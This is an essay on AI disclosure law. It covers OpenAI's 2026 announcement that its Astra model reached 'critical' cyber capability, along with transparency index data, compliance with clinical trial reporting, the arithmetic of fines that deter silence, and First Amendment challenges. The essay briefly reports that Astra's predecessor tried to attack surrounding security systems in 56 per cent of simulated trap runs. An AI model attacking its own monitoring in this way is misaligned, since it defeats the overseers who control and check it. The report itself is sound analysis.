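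In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published much more about one model than these rules appear to have required. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still testing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous abilities, a model reaches the "critical" level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

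On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, listed the finding first among the things to know about the launch.

The public therefore had 27 days' warning. Under the EU rule and SB 53, OpenAI could apparently have said nothing in public until 3 September, unless it had promised otherwise in its published framework.

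The posts also contained details that no notice would include. In one test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI disclosed that it had delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened its protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned customers that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

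But OpenAI set the threshold, designed many of the tests and picked the date. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built an internal version from 20 more recent flaws. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's results on that version, and on a set of simulated traps in which Astra's predecessor tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did.

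The disclosure was also good advertising. A company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is telling buyers that the model is very capable, and OpenAI added that Astra was its "most aligned model to date". OpenAI would have gained less by publishing a duller finding, or one that only made it look careless.

### What companies leave out

For the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues checked the same items for thirteen companies to see what each one publishes.

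| What the company publishes about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests, at release | 12 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence that its safeguards work | 3 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |

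Wan and colleagues argue that incentives explain why companies publish more results from ability tests than from risk tests. Good scores attract customers, while a published risk could help someone who later sues the company. The four companies that published risk results were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, published their training compute. Developers disclosed the least about compute for the models that outside analysts believe used the most. A notification rule adds the most for these models, because the EU notice must include the figure that the largest developers withhold.

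Companies have a lot of freedom over what they disclose voluntarily. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of the index, attributes such differences mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, since companies across the industry face similar incentives. Companies that disclose by choice can also stop. Fourteen prepared reports for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025.

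### The case for replacement and the case for both

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has come closest to arguing that required reports should replace voluntary announcements. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of its lawyers argued that the companies building AI systems should not also decide what the public gets to know about them. If every company had to report the same facts, including unflattering ones, readers could compare models. Companies would presumably still publish launch posts, but readers would not need to rely on them.

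This argument supports duties to publish, such as SB 53's transparency report, but gives little support to the idea that a confidential notice could serve the same purpose. If launch posts disappeared and only the EU notices remained, officials in Brussels would know the size of each large model, but the public would know almost nothing.

Wan and colleagues argue that law and voluntary disclosure should complement each other. Companies already have a reason to publish ability scores, but Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure about training data, compute and the effects of use, and they think governments should consider stepping in there. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the EU's code of practice, so he is not a neutral judge of such rules. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documents they prepare under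 it. Some developers also seem to see law and voluntary disclosure as complementary. Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI asked California to widen it, and both kept publishing documents of their own.

The view that required reports and voluntary announcements complement each other is more convincing, partly because each helps to check the other. If a company announces a model that must have taken far more than 10^25 FLOP to train and the Commission has no notice of it, officials can tell without an inspection that a report is missing. Researchers can also test a released model against the claims in its launch post. Neither check works for a model that the company never announces.

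### Whether legal duties make developers say less

Some critics fear that required disclosure will reduce voluntary disclosure, because any announcement could be used as evidence in court. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told the public about its testing. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish fewer findings, or to word them so vaguely that nobody could call them false.

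Writing about a California law on how platforms moderate posts, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) predicted in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* that social media companies' compliance teams would "water down their disclosures". The remark by Wan and colleagues about liability suggests that AI companies may do the same.

The fear would be easier to assess with data from 2026. The index fell in 2025, but that edition came out before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could fine anyone, and Wan and colleagues believe that EU policy had minimal effect on it. Because 55 of its 100 questions were new, it is also only a rough measure of change. Companies that had signed the EU's code, wholly or in part, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not. Legal pressure may encourage openness, or open companies may simply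 be more willing to sign. A clearer sign of influence is that Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, which matches a risk named in the code.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 mostly counts against the fear that legal duties silence developers. It published its findings on Astra while SB 53 was in force and several states were pressing it about the Hugging Face attack. The guarded answers to subpoenas that California complains of do look like legal caution, but OpenAI gave them to an investigator, not in announcements. The evidence for the fear is weak so far, but it comes largely from one company in one year.

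### What happened when a law required clinical trial results

Sponsors of American clinical trials have had a comparable duty for much longer. Researchers who test drugs and medical devices on patients have often left their results unpublished, and the published results make treatments look better than they are because successes are more likely to be published. In 2007, Congress required the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of the last patient's final check for the trial's main outcome. The rule that settled which trials were covered did not take effect until 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

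DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, searched the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (40.9 per cent) on time, and 63.8 per cent if late reports are included. The share reported on time had stopped rising in mid-2018. Anderson and colleagues (2015) had found that sponsors reported only 13.4 per cent of trials within a year, but their study included some trials that the law did not cover.

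After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about twelve times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Companies reported on time more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4 per cent reported on time.

The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial, or at least $3.65 million for a year's delay. DeVito and colleagues suggested that sponsors ignored the deadline because regulators had apparently never enforced it.

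The most recent figure is better, but it does not show how many sponsors met the deadline. Clinical Leader (2026) reported that, by the government's own analysis, 29.6 per cent of eligible studies had no results submitted. That leaves about 70 per cent with results, on time or late, compared with 63.8 per cent in 2019. The two analyses may have selected trials differently, since Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) describes the government's set as studies "highly likely" to be subject to the duty. On 30 March 2026, almost nineteen years after Congress passed the law, the FDA, the agency that approves medicines, sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials and asked them to comply voluntarily.

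Even with such poor compliance, the duty added a good deal to public knowledge. Earlier research cited by DeVito and colleagues found that registry entries were in many respects more complete than journal articles, and that the registry was often the only place a trial's results appeared. Journals also continued to publish, which supports the view that required and voluntary disclosure can coexist, and that a required public report can recover some of what researchers leave out.

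DeVito and colleagues could count the missing reports only because the registry listed the trials. AI has no public register of training runs, and the lists that the EU and New York require would not serve as one. Without such a register, outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate for AI.

One advantage of AI rules is that they apply to a few rich companies, which are more like large drug sponsors than a small university department with one overdue trial.

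### When silence pays

The clinical trials law had a substantial fine and hardly any chance that a sponsor would have to pay it. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose that a developer gains an amount G by not reporting, that the fine is F, and that p is the probability that the authorities discover the silence and impose the fine. On money alone, reporting is the better choice when

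p × F > G

Keeping a large project from competitors for some months might be worth 30 million euros or dollars, which are close enough in value for this purpose. The EU's largest fine is 3 per cent of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it depends on the company's size.

| Law and company | Largest fine | Chance of a fine at which silence stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover of 400 million | 15 million | None is high enough |
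| EU, turnover of 2 billion | 60 million | 50 per cent |
| EU, turnover of 20 billion | 600 million | 5 per cent |
| EU, turnover of 50 billion | 1.5 billion | 2 per cent |
| California, any large developer | 1 million | None is high enough |

If a company with a turnover of 20 billion gains $30 million by not reporting, the EU fine deters it when the chance of paying is above one in twenty. A single California fine of $1 million would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, because it would still be $29 million ahead.

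California's maximum fine applies to each violation, so the fines would outweigh the gain only after more than 30 violations, all discovered and fined in full. If each missing quarterly summary counted as one violation, that would take nearly eight years. Under New York's higher fine for repeat offences, eleven violations would be enough. The EU figures assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If it typically imposed a tenth of that, the company with a turnover of 20 billion would need to face a 50 per cent chance of being fined for the expected fine to match the gain.

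The calculation leaves out several things that matter, starting with lawsuits. California wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the misconduct it alleges. If a company that is caught loses the gain as well as the fine, the condition becomes

p × (F + G) > G

If a company gains 30 million by breaking the rules, and loses that gain and pays a 1 million fine when it is caught, the chance of detection must exceed 30/31, or about 97 per cent, to make the violation unprofitable on average. Taking away the profits helps little because a company that escapes detection keeps them.

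Damage to reputation could matter more than the fine. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent and the fine is 1 million, the company would have to lose a further 599 million from exposure to make silence unprofitable. That is about 3 per cent of annual sales for a company with sales of 20 billion, and a serious scandal might well cause a loss of that size.

Whistleblowers raise the chance that an unreported model is discovered. If 50 people know about the model and each has a 1 per cent chance of speaking up, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. In practice colleagues influence one another's decisions to speak up, as the silence around He Jiankui's work suggests.

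Companies also obey laws for reasons other than money, and most of their staff would refuse to help hide a report that the law clearly required. These motives probably do more for compliance than a $1 million fine. They have less effect when the duty is vague, because a company can send a report with little information and believe it has complied. The calculation covers only companies that file no report at all.

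Confidentiality also reduces the gain from silence, because a developer that fears its competitors loses little by telling a few officials about a model. If the gain falls from 30 million to 3 million, the chance of a penalty needed to deter silence in the EU example falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only public reports could replace announcements, but developers also have the most to gain by withholding them.

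### The free-speech objection

In the United States, companies can challenge a duty to report as a violation of the First Amendment, which protects people from compelled speech. How strictly a court examines the law depends on the kind of speech. Courts readily accept a requirement to state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, but they examine other rules on commercial speech more closely. When a law compels non-commercial speech on a particular subject, the state must usually prove that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test, called strict scrutiny.

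The leading recent case is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024), about a 2022 California law on social media. The law, AB 587, required large platforms to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories, and on what they did about such posts. X Corp., which owns the platform X, sued. A district judge refused to block the law in December 2023, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision.

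California replied that the law was "only a transparency measure" about the companies' product, and that a platform had to report only on policies it already had. The three judges answered that a law compelling non-commercial speech faces strict scrutiny even if it is purely about transparency. They held that a company's definition of hate speech is an opinion on a disputed political question, and reasoned that if writing such opinions into a company policy made them commercial, the state could compel almost any disclosure from a business. The judges accepted that California had a reasonable interest in transparency, but thought it could have required less, for instance by asking whether a platform moderated a category but not how the platform defined it.

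The case ended in a settlement in February 2025. According to California Insider's *California and X Corp. Reach Settlement in First Amendment Dispute*, the agreement declares that the disputed provisions violate the First Amendment. The duty to post terms of service survived because X Corp. had not appealed it. AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024), a commentary from a conservative think tank, called the appeal court's ruling an important victory for free speech.

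xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot and now the owner of X, has brought a similar challenge against an AI law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

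In March 2026 the district court refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the court treated the summaries as commercial speech, subject to intermediate scrutiny. It also found that xAI had not described its claimed secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from common knowledge in the field. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* calls this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. That slightly overstates the ruling, because the judge decided only that the law could operate in the meantime.

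xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the court that had ruled for X Corp. In July 2026 supporters of the law filed briefs there, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that defends the law, expected a decision later in the year. CAIDP also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. The Knight Institute's brief argued that governments should have wide latitude to require accurate information about commercial products. Another brief came from a legal advocacy group and 28 scholars and civil society organisations, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

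Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the level of scrutiny the Ninth Circuit chooses may shape how courts treat AI transparency laws beyond those on training data. It also argues that such laws remain viable if legislators draft them carefully.

A court would probably accept the requirements in state AI laws to report plain facts, such as a release date, a compute total or an injury. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk are easier to challenge, because a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to give an opinion on a disputed question, namely whether its model might help to kill more than 50 people. California would answer that the summary describes tests of a product on sale. That answer is weaker for the confidential summaries about internal use, because a model used only internally is not on sale.

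Legislators who want a reporting law to survive in court have reason to ask for short, factual statements. These are useful to regulators but contain little of what people now learn from a launch post.
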